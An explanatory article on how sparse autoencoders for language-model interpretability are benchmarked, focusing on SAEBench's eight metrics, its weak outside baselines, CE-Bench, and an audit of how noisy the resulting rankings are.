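# Sparse-autoencoder benchmark suites: comparing autoencoders with each other and with outside methods

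## Sparse autoencoders, benchmark suites and four kinds of comparison

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. At any moment that activity is a long list of numbers with no obvious meaning. The SAE rewrites the list as a sum of a few parts from a large learned set, and researchers hope that a person can understand each part by itself. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how neural networks compute their outputs.

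Researchers have proposed many SAE designs and compare them using benchmark suites, fixed collections of tests on which every SAE gets a score. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), now the standard suite, scored more than 200 SAEs on eight measures. Such a suite shows which SAE scores best. It is less informative about whether anyone should use an SAE at all, because other methods, some of them very simple, can do many of the jobs people have in mind for SAEs, such as detecting a topic in a model's activity or keeping the model off that topic.

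### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, a stack of layers then works on that vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this process as a running sum. Each layer reads from a shared vector, which the paper calls the residual stream, and adds its result back in. At any depth, the residual stream equals the token's original vector plus the output of every layer so far.

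An activation vector is the set of values at one point in the network, for one token of one text. For most SAEs in the benchmark literature, that point is the residual stream somewhere in the middle of the model. The vector has hundreds of values in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google used in much SAE research, it has 2,304.

You learn little from looking at the entries one at a time. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that if you rotated the whole space of the residual stream and adjusted the model's matrices to match, the model would behave exactly as before. So there is no particular reason for entry number 417 to stand for anything. The neurons inside a layer do have fixed identities, but they often respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron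 that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

Their suspected cause is superposition. On this hypothesis, a network represents more features (properties of the input, such as "this text is in Arabic") than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space. Because there are more directions than dimensions, the directions have to overlap, but this does little harm as long as only a few features are present at once.

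### What a sparse autoencoder computes

If the hypothesis is right, every activation vector is roughly a weighted sum of a few directions from a much larger set, and the task is to recover the set. The basic SAE does this with two equations, and a third that defines what training minimises:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E\,x + b_E)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_D\,h + b_D$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|h\|_1$$

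Here $x$ is the activation vector. The encoder, in the top line, multiplies $x$ by a matrix, adds a constant vector and sets every negative result to zero (the ReLU step). The output $h$ is much longer than $x$, often 32 times as long, which gives 73,728 entries for Gemma-2-2B. Each entry is called a latent, and its value on a given input is its activation.

The decoder, in the middle line, rebuilds the vector as $\hat{x} = b_D + \sum_j h_j d_j$, where $d_j$ is the $j$-th column of $W_D$. That column is the latent's direction, and the full set of directions is the dictionary. The inputs that switch a latent on and the direction it contributes when it is on may not be equally easy to understand.

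The loss, in the bottom line, also has two terms. One is the reconstruction error, which is the squared distance between $x$ and $\hat{x}$. The other is a penalty on the sum of the activations, weighted by $\lambda$. Researchers want to keep L0 low, the average number of latents active on one input, but they penalize the sum instead because L0 is a count and changes in jumps, which makes it awkward for gradient-based training. Designers usually hold every direction at length one, since training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions to compensate.

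A made-up example shows the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. Let $x = (3, 4.1)$, let the dictionary hold the directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, and set $\lambda = 0.1$ and the constants to zero. Using the two axis directions with weights 3 and 4.1 reconstructs $x$ exactly, so the loss is just the penalty, 0.71. Using only the slanted direction with weight 5 gives $(3, 4)$, with a squared error of 0.01 and a penalty of 0.5, for a total loss of 0.51. Minimizing the loss therefore favors the slightly inaccurate reconstruction with one active latent over the exact one with two. Later designs enforce sparsity differently (TopK, for example, keeps only the $k$ largest activations), but they still trade accuracy for sparsity.

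In one successful case, Bricken and colleagues trained an SAE on a one-layer model and found a latent for Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activated the latent and 98% of those that activated it strongly. Setting the latent to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. No single neuron in the model corresponded to the latent.

### Why SAEs are hard to grade

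Arabic script is a convenient case because anyone can check, character by character, whether a text contains it. Most latents can't be checked this way. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) point out in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* that nobody knows a model's true features, and that finding them is the reason for using SAEs.

Bricken and colleagues had already looked for a single metric that could serve the purpose test loss serves elsewhere in machine learning, but found none satisfactory. One candidate, based on information theory, did not generally track how interpretable the features looked. They instead inspected latents by eye, checked how often latents fire, measured reconstruction error, and ran toy models whose features they had chosen themselves. They also left open whether models are in some fundamental sense made of features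 or whether features are only a convenient description after the fact. If features are only a description, there may be no true set of features to check an autoencoder against.

Karvonen and colleagues use an extreme case to argue against grading an SAE only on sparsity and reconstruction, the two quantities it trains on. An SAE with unlimited latents and an L0 of 1 could in theory reconstruct everything perfectly and offer no insight into the model.

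Less extreme cases go wrong too. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built synthetic activations out of 3,200 known directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some far more frequent than others. They trained four SAE designs on the data and measured reconstruction by explained variance:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\mathbb{E}[x]\|_2^2}$$

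The reconstruction score is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for an SAE that does no better than always guessing the average vector. All four designs scored about 0.71, but TopK recovered 43% of the true directions, while the other three recovered only 7 to 9%, almost all of them the most frequent ones. Synthetic data is much tidier than a language model, so these percentages may not carry over. Still, designs with similar reconstruction scores differed about fivefold in how many true directions they recovered, which reconstruction was supposed to indicate.

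So researchers use substitute measures, or proxies. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) sorts them into structural metrics, such as reconstruction, sparsity and how often each latent fires, and functional metrics, which concern what the SAE is useful for. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) observes that SAE research advances by comparing small changes, such as a different penalty or a new activation function, and that later work builds on whichever variant did better. If the proxies rank SAEs badly, researchers put effort into changes that only look like improvements.

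### Four things to compare an SAE with

A score of 0.74 on a test means little without other scores on the same test to compare it with. Researchers have used four kinds of comparator, and they learn something different from each.

An SAE is usually compared with other SAEs. This within-family comparison shows which of several SAEs does best on a given measure, so it suits someone who has already decided to use an SAE and needs to pick a design or setting.

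An external baseline is a method that is not an SAE and could do the same job. Researchers use it to find out whether the SAE is worth having for that job. The two simplest baselines work directly on activation vectors and need examples with labels, some where the concept is present ($X^+$) and some where it is absent ($X^-$). Difference-in-means subtracts one average from the other:

$$w = \frac{1}{|X^+|}\sum_{x\in X^+} x \;-\; \frac{1}{|X^-|}\sum_{x\in X^-} x$$

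The result is a direction $w$. A large dot product $x\cdot w$ indicates that the concept is present in a new activation vector $x$. Adding a multiple of $w$ to the model's activations while it runs pushes the model towards the concept. A linear probe also gives a direction $w$, but finds it by training. The sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-x\cdot w})$, turns $x\cdot w$ into a probability, and training adjusts $w$ until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible.

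*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares both methods with SAEs. For controlling a model, it also includes prompting (asking the model in words) and fine-tuning (training it further), the two tools that most people already use.

Comparing SAEs with methods that depend on labels is fairer than it may seem. An SAE learns without labels, but a practitioner who wants to detect one particular concept still has to find the right latents among tens of thousands, and often uses labels to do so. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, chose the latents whose average activation differed most between positive and negative examples, which is difference-in-means applied to latents instead of raw activations. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, accordingly ask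 for SAEs and the methods they are compared with to have matched labels and tuning effort.

A null control is a deliberately weakened baseline, such as an SAE whose directions stay frozen at random values. It shows how much of a score is possible without the learning that the score is meant to reflect. If the baseline does nearly as well as the trained SAE, a high score is poor evidence that the SAE has learned anything meaningful.

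The skyline, at the other end, is a method with extra information whose score marks what is attainable. Makelov and colleagues built one for a small task in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", the model should continue with "Mary". They labelled each prompt by its two names and their order, used the labels to compute a dictionary for exactly those attributes, and took its performance as the reference for SAEs. They acknowledged that a dictionary made from attributes people picked may undervalue an SAE that divides the task in another, equally workable way. Chanin avoided this problem by using synthetic data, where a perfect oracle can hold the true feature directions and return their exact activations.

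A method's role can depend on who is using it. For example, a linear probe trained on a thousand labels is an external baseline for someone who has those labels, but a skyline for someone who couldn't get them.

### An invented example

Suppose three SAEs, A, B and C, score 0.70, 0.72 and 0.74 on a test of concept detection. The scores are invented and, for simplicity, free of noise. C is the best of the three on this test and A is the worst.

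If the best outside method scores 0.65, all three SAEs beat it, and even A, the weakest, does so by 0.05. If it scores 0.94, C falls short by 0.20, five times the whole spread between the SAEs, and someone who only wants to detect the concept has no reason to use any of them. The order of the SAEs is C, B, A either way, because subtracting the same baseline from every score can't change their order. A suite could therefore rank SAEs correctly and still leave a reader not knowing whether any of them beats the outside method.

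The null control and the skyline also affect how these scores should be interpreted. If the null control scores 0.69, learning has added only 0.01 to 0.05, so 0.74 is less impressive than it looked. If the skyline is 0.76, C is already close to the best score the task allows, but if it is 0.99, a better design could score much higher.

### What counts as useful

An SAE is useful for a task if it improves on what a practitioner would otherwise use. Kantamneni and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure that they call the "Quiver of Arrows". Take the methods a practitioner already has, the quiver $Q$. For each task, pick whichever method does best on validation data, and record its score $s$ on separate test data. Then add the SAE to the quiver and repeat. In symbols,

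$$\text{gain} = s\big(\text{pick from } Q \cup \{\text{SAE}\}\big) - s\big(\text{pick from } Q\big)$$

In the invented example, if validation scores correctly identify the better method, adding C gains 0.09 when the outside method scores 0.65 and nothing when it scores 0.94. Under this rule, an SAE that loses on average can still add value if it wins on some tasks and can be identified as the winner in advance. The gain can also be negative, because the method that scores best on validation data sometimes does worse on the test. Picking the winner by its test score would hide these losses and favour whichever side entered more candidates.

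SAEs may offer improvements other than accuracy. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting from a well-tuned probe when the target is known in advance. They find SAEs more compelling when one reusable vocabulary of latents supports discovery or comparison across many questions, or when SAEs have a demonstrated advantage in cost or precision. These are also claims of usefulness, so they need to be tested against an alternative, as claims about accuracy do.

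An SAE's usefulness in this sense is separate from its quality, which Chanin defines as how closely the learned directions match semantically meaningful features. SAEs can keep improving in quality and still perform worse than linear probes on every task people care about.

Controlling a model's output is also separate from finding a real feature of the model, something the model itself computes with. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case where researchers edited a model along a direction made of two components. One component tracked the concept but had no connection to the output. The other could affect the output but was normally inactive. The edit passed a signal from the first to the second and changed the model's answer through a route the model had not been using. The edit therefore worked as control but would be false as an explanation of the model's ordinary behaviour. Conversely,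 researchers can remove a feature that the model does use and see no change, because a second pathway performs the same function.

Kantamneni and colleagues nevertheless argue that, with no ground truth available, SAEs that really capture a model's concepts should help on some real, hard-to-fake task, so success there would be indirect evidence that they do. Failure on one task is weaker evidence against SAEs, because they might still help on others. The researchers themselves say that their probing results cannot rule out usefulness elsewhere.

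## What SAEBench measures and which outside methods it already includes

SAEBench tests SAEs on several tasks. Karvonen and colleagues argue that because no single metric is ideal, researchers should use a range of metrics tied to properties practitioners care about. They released a beta version in December 2024 and the full suite in March 2025, and published the paper that summer at ICML, a machine learning conference.

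SAEBench trains its own SAEs, in seven designs. The three equations above describe the basic ReLU design. TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Gated SAEs change how the encoder decides which latents are on, and P-anneal changes the sparsity penalty during training. Matryoshka SAEs, named after the Russian dolls, have nested dictionaries. A small group of latents has to reconstruct the activation vector on its own, then a larger group that contains the small one has to do the same, and so on. This is meant to put broad concepts in the small groups and finer ones in the latents that only the larger groups include.

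Each design comes in three widths (about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents) and six target values of L0, from 20 to 640. The activations come from the middle of two models, layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 8 of the much smaller Pythia-160M. Across all the designs, that makes 252 combinations, consistent with the "over 200" SAEs in the paper. All were trained on the same 500 million tokens in the same order, so the training data can't explain a difference between two scores.

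Running the eight metrics on one SAE takes about 110 minutes on a single consumer graphics card, after two and a half hours of preparation shared by all the SAEs. The authors wanted the suite to be quick enough for people developing new designs to run often. They don't combine the eight scores into one number because the metrics have different scales and noise levels, and any weighting would be arbitrary.

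### Reconstruction and readable latents

Loss recovered is the most traditional of the eight. It measures how well the language model still works when the SAE's reconstruction takes the place of the real activation vector:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

$H_{\text{orig}}$ is the unmodified model's loss at predicting the next token, $H^*$ is its loss with $\hat{x}$ in place of $x$, and $H_0$ is its loss when $x$ is set to zero. These losses compare the model running on $\hat{x}$ with the same model in two other states, intact and badly damaged.

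Zeroing the vector raises the loss so much that SAEs can score close to 1 even when they do quite different amounts of harm. Suppose the loss is 2.5 normally, 12 with the vector zeroed and 2.7 with the SAE in place. The score is then 0.98. An SAE that did twice as much harm, with a loss of 2.9, would still score 0.96. Conmy, a SAEBench co-author, wrote on the forum LessWrong about an earlier SAE paper that he did not think zeroing was a great baseline and that the team used it mostly for continuity with previous work. Replacing the vector with its average is an alternative, but it requires choosing which data to average over.

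The autointerp score uses a language model to estimate whether people could understand the latents. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, reads passages on which a latent was active, with the activating tokens marked, and writes a short description of what the latent responds to. In a separate step, it receives 14 unmarked passages: ten random ones, two on which the latent fired most strongly, and two drawn with a probability that rises with activation. Using only the description, it predicts which passages activate the latent. The score is the accuracy of these predictions over a sample of 1,000 latents.

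If none of the ten random passages activates the latent, a judge that always answered "no" would be right on 10 out of 14, or 71%. The score of 0.84 that Chanin measured for a 65,000-latent SAE from Google's Gemma Scope collection is only about 13 percentage points above that.

### Detecting a concept with a few latents

For k-sparse probing, Karvonen and colleagues assembled 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets. The tasks include identifying the profession of a biography's subject, the language of a parliamentary speech, the programming language of a piece of code and the topic of a news story. For each task, they average each latent's activation over the tokens of a text, pick the $k$ latents whose averages differ most between positive and negative examples, and fit a linear probe to those $k$ averages on 4,000 texts. They report the probe's accuracy on 1,000 other texts.

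SAEBench tests $k$ = 1, 2 and 5 latents but focuses on 1, because a concept is easiest for a person to use when a single latent represents it. On the same Gemma Scope SAE, Chanin got an average accuracy of 0.72 with one latent and 0.85 with five.

The absorption metric detects cases where a general latent stays off because a more specific latent has absorbed its direction. Suppose an SAE has one latent for "starts with S" and another for the word "short". Because "short" always starts with S, the SAE lowers its sparsity penalty by folding the S direction into the "short" latent and leaving the general latent off for that word. The general latent then seems to mean "starts with S" and fires on, say, 95% of such words, but misses the rest for no apparent reason.

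To measure this, the researchers train an ordinary linear probe on the raw activations for each first letter and treat its direction $p$ as the truth. They use k-sparse probing to find the main latents for the letter. Then they look at tokens that the probe classifies correctly but where the main latents supply less of the direction $p$ than the activation vector contains, and compute what share other latents supply:

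$$\text{absorption} = \frac{\sum_{i\in \text{other}} a_i\, d_i\cdot p}{\sum_{i\in \text{other}} a_i\, d_i\cdot p \;+\; \sum_{i\in \text{main}} a_i\, d_i\cdot p}$$

Here $a_i$ is a latent's activation, $d_i$ is its direction, and "other" covers only latents that point the same way as $p$. If the main latent contributes 1 on the word "short" and the "short" latent contributes 3, absorption on that token is 0.75. The final score averages absorption over all the tokens that the probe classified correctly, counting those without absorption as 0. The charts show one minus this average, so higher is better.

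### Changing one thing and leaving the rest alone

The remaining four metrics involve an intervention, and what they test is whether related concepts live in separate latents.

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) begins with a classifier that has learned the wrong lesson. The researchers take biographies of professors and nurses and train a linear classifier on a set in which every professor is a man and every nurse a woman, so it mixes up profession and gender. They train another probe to detect gender, use it to find the $n$ latents that matter most for gender, and set those latents to zero. Finally they test the original classifier on a balanced set with all four combinations. The score is

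$$S_{\text{SCR}} = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

where $A_{\text{base}}$ is the classifier's accuracy before the latents go to zero, $A_{\text{abl}}$ is its accuracy afterwards, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of a probe trained directly on profession. If these are 0.62, 0.71 and 0.92 (invented figures), the SAE has repaired 0.09 out of a possible 0.30 and scores 0.30. The suite uses four pairs of professions and four pairs of Amazon product categories, with the reviewer's sentiment in the role of gender. It varies $n$ from 5 to 500, and the main results use 20, about as many latents as a person could inspect by hand.

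Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) extends the idea to datasets without a built-in correlation. Take five professions and train a probe for each. Then zero the latents most relevant to accountants and see what happens to all five probes. The accountant probe should get worse and the other four should not. Let $A_j$ be the normal accuracy of the probe for class $j$, and $A_{i,j}$ its accuracy after the latents for class $i$ go to zero. Then

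$$S_{\text{TPP}} = \operatorname{mean}_{i=j}\,(A_j - A_{i,j}) \;-\; \operatorname{mean}_{i\neq j}\,(A_j - A_{i,j})$$

An average loss of 0.20 on the intended probes and 0.03 on the others gives a score of 0.17. The paper prints both differences in the reverse order, but that would give a good SAE a negative score, and the text treats high scores as good, so the form above is presumably intended. The formula uses only results from the same probes before and after the edit, so it involves no rival method. Chanin's audit found that both SCR and TPP work so poorly at their standard settings that researchers shouldn't use them to evaluate SAEs.

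RAVEL, short for Resolving Attribute–Value Entanglements in Language Models, is more ambitious because it changes what the model writes. The aim is, for example, to make the model say that Paris is in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French. The suite does this for cities (country, continent and language) and for Nobel laureates (country of birth, field and gender). It uses the 500 entities and 90 prompt templates on which the unmodified model is most accurate.

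The procedure encodes the tokens "Paris" and "Tokyo" with the SAE, and a learned binary mask selects which latent values to copy from Tokyo to Paris. The researchers fit the mask on 7,000 examples, half of which train it to change the target attribute and half to leave the other attributes unchanged. They decode the edited latents, insert the result into the residual stream at the last token of the name, and let the model complete the prompt. On 3,000 further examples, they measure how often the country changes as intended (the cause score) and how often the other attributes stay the same (the isolation score). The disentanglement score is the average of the two.

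The unlearning metric tests whether an SAE can be used to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, as measured by WMDP-bio, a multiple-choice test on hazardous biology. Karvonen and colleagues discard latents that fire too often on Wikipedia text, then take the 10 or 20 that fire most often on hazardous biology text. Whenever one of these latents fires, they set it to a negative value. They try 16 combinations of settings and keep those under which the model retains more than 99% accuracy on unrelated subjects such as geography and US history. The score is based on the lowest WMDP-bio accuracy among those combinations.

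The test uses only questions that the unedited model answers correctly in every ordering of the options, and that model is the only baseline. The score gives an idea of how much one SAE can remove compared with another. It doesn't show whether an SAE is a good tool for unlearning, because the procedure includes no comparison with fine-tuning the model to forget or with any other unlearning method.

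### The outside methods already in the suite

SAEBench includes some non-SAE methods, more than its critics might suggest, but most of them are poor substitutes for the methods a practitioner would use.

The most visible outside method is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most. Karvonen and colleagues include it in all their charts. They fit it on 200 million activation vectors and treat each component as a latent. The encoder rotates each vector onto the components and the decoder rotates it back, so the reconstruction is perfect.

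PCA is hard to compare with SAEs on a chart of score against L0. Nearly every PCA component is nonzero on every input, so its L0 is about the full dimension of the model, which is 2,304 for Gemma-2-2B, while the SAEs range from about 20 to 1,000. The suite's version of PCA keeps all the components, so its perfect score on loss recovered is uninformative. A version that kept only the largest few components on each input could be compared with SAEs at the same L0.

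PCA is a fairer comparison in sparse probing, where one component is compared with one latent. The SAEs do better, and Karvonen and colleagues report that the gap grows substantially as $k$ goes from 1 to 5. But the widest SAEs have about 28 times as many candidates to pick from, because PCA can't have more components than the model has dimensions, as they note on the project's website. PCA also learns without labels, although the person running the probing test has labels and could make better use of them.

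Sparse probing has a second outside comparator, which applies the same procedure to single entries of the residual stream instead of latents. It reaches 0.65 at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, and all the SAEs clearly beat it. But Elhage and colleagues' rotation argument implies that there is little reason for a single entry of that vector to mean anything. Beating this comparator is therefore a weak test, though it usefully shows that the SAE has found better axes than the residual stream's arbitrary ones.

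The obvious alternative is a linear probe on the whole vector, which needs the same labelled texts but no SAE. The suite's main probing results leave it out. The paper reports one figure for such a probe, 94% accuracy on the residual stream of Pythia-1B, in an appendix about a different experiment. The 0.65 comes from another model, so the difference between the two figures isn't an exact gap, but a full probe is plainly a much stronger baseline than a single channel.

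For autointerp, SAEBench compares Gemma Scope SAEs with the model's own neurons, PCA components and raw residual-stream entries. The SAEs consistently win by a wide margin. This comparison is closer to a real choice, because someone who wants readable units and has no particular concept in mind could have started from neurons. SAEBench calls the residual-stream version a notably weak baseline. The result supports the claim that SAE latents are easier to describe than the units people had before, but it doesn't show whether the descriptions are useful.

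SAEBench also uses an outside method to calculate SCR scores. The formula includes the accuracy of an oracle probe, which is an ordinary classifier trained on the right labels. That accuracy is the same whichever SAE is under test, so on a given dataset it scales all the scores equally and can't change their order. Including it makes the score a fraction of the accuracy that training on the right labels would have recovered. Chanin measured an SCR score of 0.17 for the Gemma Scope SAE with ten latents removed, so the SAE recovered about a sixth of that accuracy.

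The formula includes no other method of removing the bias. The procedure already trains a gender probe to choose the latents, so one could delete that probe's direction from the activation vector, using the same labels and no SAE, and measure how much accuracy returns. The paper reports no such test. Similarly, the absorption metric uses the linear probe's answers as the correct ones, so an SAE can at best match the probe.

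The strongest outside method in the suite is Multitask Distributed Alignment Search (MDAS), a supervised technique used on RAVEL. It learns its own directions for each attribute instead of choosing among an SAE's latents. MDAS reached a disentanglement score of 0.87, compared with Chanin's figure of 0.71 for the Gemma Scope SAE.

The paper calls MDAS's score of 0.87 a skyline, which seems too favourable to the SAEs. For a user with enough compute, MDAS is a competing method with a better score. Fitting the SAE's mask already takes 7,000 labelled examples, so anyone who can run the SAE version probably has the data MDAS needs. MDAS does need more training (ten passes through the data, against two for the mask) and has many more parameters to fit.

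The software's design helps explain this selection. According to the documentation for the suite's package, *SAE Bench*, the evaluations can run on any SAE object that has an encode function, a decode function and a few settings. PCA and a raw list of neurons can easily be put in this form, but a prompt or a fine-tuned model can't. The "directly comparable baselines" that the documentation recommends are other SAEs, and it offers the suite's own SAEs as a ready-made set.

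The package now has a ninth evaluation, a larger probing test based on the work of Kantamneni and colleagues. According to Chanin, it uses 113 datasets instead of five and tunes the probe more carefully. The underlying software, *SAE Probes Benchmark*, can also train ordinary probes on the raw activations and save the results in a matching format, but this requires a separate command. Users who run only the SAE benchmark get no baseline score.

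### An admission without its appendix

In the June 2025 version of the paper, Karvonen and colleagues state that baseline methods outperform SAEs on several of the benchmark tasks, which the first version, from March, did not say. They say they kept those tasks "to ensure coverage of diverse evaluation criteria". They add that most of the tasks are relevant to practical problems, while some, such as sparse probing and absorption, are diagnostic.

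The new sentence refers readers to Appendix D for details that the appendix doesn't contain. The appendix explains how the PCA baseline works, lists the settings of each metric and gives the 0.87 on RAVEL. It doesn't name the tasks on which baselines win, and it has no table comparing SAEs and baselines side by side. It has barely changed since March, when the paper didn't yet include the new sentence. Careful readers who know to look can piece together part of the answer from the RAVEL skyline and the 94% probe.

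Coverage is a good enough reason to keep a task that SAEs lose if the goal is to choose among SAEs. An SAE that puts "French text" in one latent differs from one that spreads it over fifty, however well a linear probe does. But the same score can mislead people who take it as evidence of practical value. In the December 2024 post that introduced the suite, Karvonen and colleagues called performance on downstream tasks "a robust signal of usefulness". Where a simpler method does the task better, a rise in the SAE's score shows that it is getting closer to matching a method people already have.

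In a later update to that post, they are more guarded and write that most of the metrics are meant for comparing different SAEs on the same model. They were discussing a test in which they trained SAEs on a model with random weights, but the description is fair for the suite as a whole.

### How the seven designs ranked

SAEBench's best-known result concerns Matryoshka SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues found that, in the usual L0 range of roughly 40 to 200, these SAEs performed best on five of the eight metrics (absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP). The project's website lists them as only "near best" on sparse probing, so the count of five is slightly generous. Karvonen and colleagues put the margin over other designs at 30 to 40% on absorption and SCR.

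Yet Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct slightly worse than several of their rivals. Below an L0 of 100, they ranked fifth of seven on loss recovered, behind BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU and Gated, and ahead of P-anneal and ReLU. Most papers on new designs had looked only at reconstruction at a given sparsity. The best argument for the suite is that its newer metrics can lead to a different choice of SAE than this traditional measure does. The result doesn't establish which choice is right, however, and Chanin advises against two metrics, both among the five that favour Matryoshka.

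Above an L0 of 200, though, Matryoshka SAEs were often no better than the others, and wide ReLU SAEs in that denser range scored highest on one-latent probing. The Matryoshka advantage on SCR also disappeared in Pythia-160M. The authors suspect that such a small model doesn't represent professions and demographic traits robustly enough for the test to work. They may well be right, but then the headline ranking is based largely on one layer of one model.

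The website reports that TopK, BatchTopK, P-anneal, Gated and JumpReLU SAEs were often hard to tell apart on the suite's metrics, even though their inventors had presented them as improving reconstruction. ReLU did worst overall, scoring below the other designs on five of the eight metrics.

Going from 4,000 to 65,000 latents improved loss recovered and autointerp for every design, but worsened absorption and, for most designs, SCR. SAEBench attributes this to wider SAEs splitting one concept over several narrow latents, so that removing a fixed number of latents removes less of the concept. Matryoshka SAEs mostly avoided these losses. Their SCR improved and their absorption worsened only slightly, perhaps because their small inner groups preserve the broad concepts. The comparison held training data constant, so the wider SAEs also used more compute.

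No single L0 was best on every metric. Sparser SAEs tended to score better on autointerp, while TPP and RAVEL scores were best at an L0 above 400, well outside the range most researchers use. SAEBench suggests an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise.

In the December 2024 beta of SAEBench, ReLU SAEs appeared to suffer less from absorption than newer designs. In the full release, after the team had improved its training recipe for ReLU SAEs, they showed the most absorption of all. The team thinks the earlier result probably arose because many latents in the old ReLU SAEs never fired. A ranking of designs can therefore partly reflect how well each one was trained, which is also a problem for comparisons with outside methods.

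### CE-Bench, a cheaper suite of the same kind

*CE-Bench* (Gulko, Peng and Kumar, 2025) is designed to measure interpretability without using a language model as a judge, since such judges can be biased and their answers may vary between runs. The researchers had GPT-4.1 write 5,000 pairs of short stories about 1,000 subjects. In one pair, the first story describes a supercomputer that solves the world's problems, and the second describes a useless device that can't add two numbers.

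The test runs both stories through the model and the SAE and averages each latent's activation over each story, which gives two vectors, $V_1$ and $V_2$. The contrastive score $C$ is the largest entry of $|V_1 - V_2|$ after rescaling, so it is high if some latent reacts very differently to the two stories. The independence score $I$ is the largest entry of $|(V_1 + V_2) - I_{\text{avg}}|$, also rescaled, where $I_{\text{avg}}$ is the average of $V_1 + V_2$ over all the pairs. It is high if some latent responds unusually strongly or weakly to this subject. The final score is

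$$C + I - 0.25\,S$$

where $S$ is a sparsity term that counts against the SAE.

Gulko and colleagues checked CE-Bench's scores against SAEBench's autointerp scores for 48 SAEs, which they treat as the ground truth. The two scores ranked 77% of SAE pairs in the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.71, compared with 0.55 when the sparsity term was left out. They chose the term's weight, 0.25, because it gave the best agreement with SAEBench, and they don't report testing it on a separate set of SAEs, so 0.71 is probably somewhat too high. Agreement with autointerp also doesn't show that either score measures interpretability well, because both could share a bias, for instance towards sparser SAEs.

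CE-Bench is narrower than SAEBench because it compares SAEs only with other SAEs, not with PCA, neurons or probes. TopK and P-anneal SAEs rank highest on CE-Bench, but the comparison omits Matryoshka SAEs, which lead on SAEBench, because the researchers had no SAEBench interpretability scores for them.

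## Whether the rankings among sparse autoencoders are reliable

A ranking of SAEs is useful only if a second run would give much the same order and the SAEs near the top really are better. In May 2026, Chanin, a co-author of SAEBench, published an audit that tested both conditions. It covers six evaluations: SCR, TPP, autointerp, RAVEL, the original sparse probing, and sae-probes, a newer version of sparse probing with 113 datasets. The advice against SCR and TPP comes from this audit, which also gives reasons to be careful with most of the other scores.

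### The same SAE, scored five times

SAEBench scores depend partly on the random seed, which determines, for example, which 1,000 latents the autointerp test samples. Chanin ran each evaluation five times on the same SAE, the 65,000-latent Gemma Scope SAE for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with a new seed each time. Any spread in the scores therefore comes from the evaluation itself, and Chanin calls it reseed noise.

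The coefficient of variation (CV) expresses this noise as the standard deviation of the five scores divided by their mean. For ordinary sparse probing with one latent, the mean was 0.722 and the standard deviation 0.009, a CV of 1.2%. The CV makes accuracy scores look steadier than they are, though, because guessing scores 0.5 on a balanced yes-or-no task. As a share of the 0.222 by which the mean exceeds guessing, the standard deviation is about 4%, close to the CV of SCR.

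The minimum reliable difference is more practical. Suppose someone scores two SAEs once each. If each score has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the difference between them has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{2}$. With $\sigma$ known exactly, two equally good SAEs would differ by more than 1.96 times that amount only 5% of the time. But the audit has only an estimate, $s$, from five runs, so it replaces 1.96 with 2.776, the corresponding value from the t-distribution with four degrees of freedom:

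$$|\Delta|^* = t_{0.025,\,4}\cdot s\sqrt{2} \approx 2.776 \times 1.414 \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

For one-latent sparse probing, that gives 3.93 × 0.009, or 0.035. An SAE that scores 0.74 on this test hasn't reliably beaten one that scores 0.72.

| Metric | Mean | Standard deviation | CV | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, k = 1 | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
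| Autointerp | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.722 | 0.009 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | 0.351 | 0.022 | 6.2% | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 23% | 0.083 |
| TPP, 500 latents removed | 0.345 | 0.010 | 2.8% | 0.039 |

On TPP with 50 latents, the threshold for separating two SAEs with a single run is almost as large as the score. With ten latents, which the audit treats as the standard setting, the mean score is 0.025 and the threshold is about 0.039, so a second SAE would have to score more than two and a half times as high as the first.

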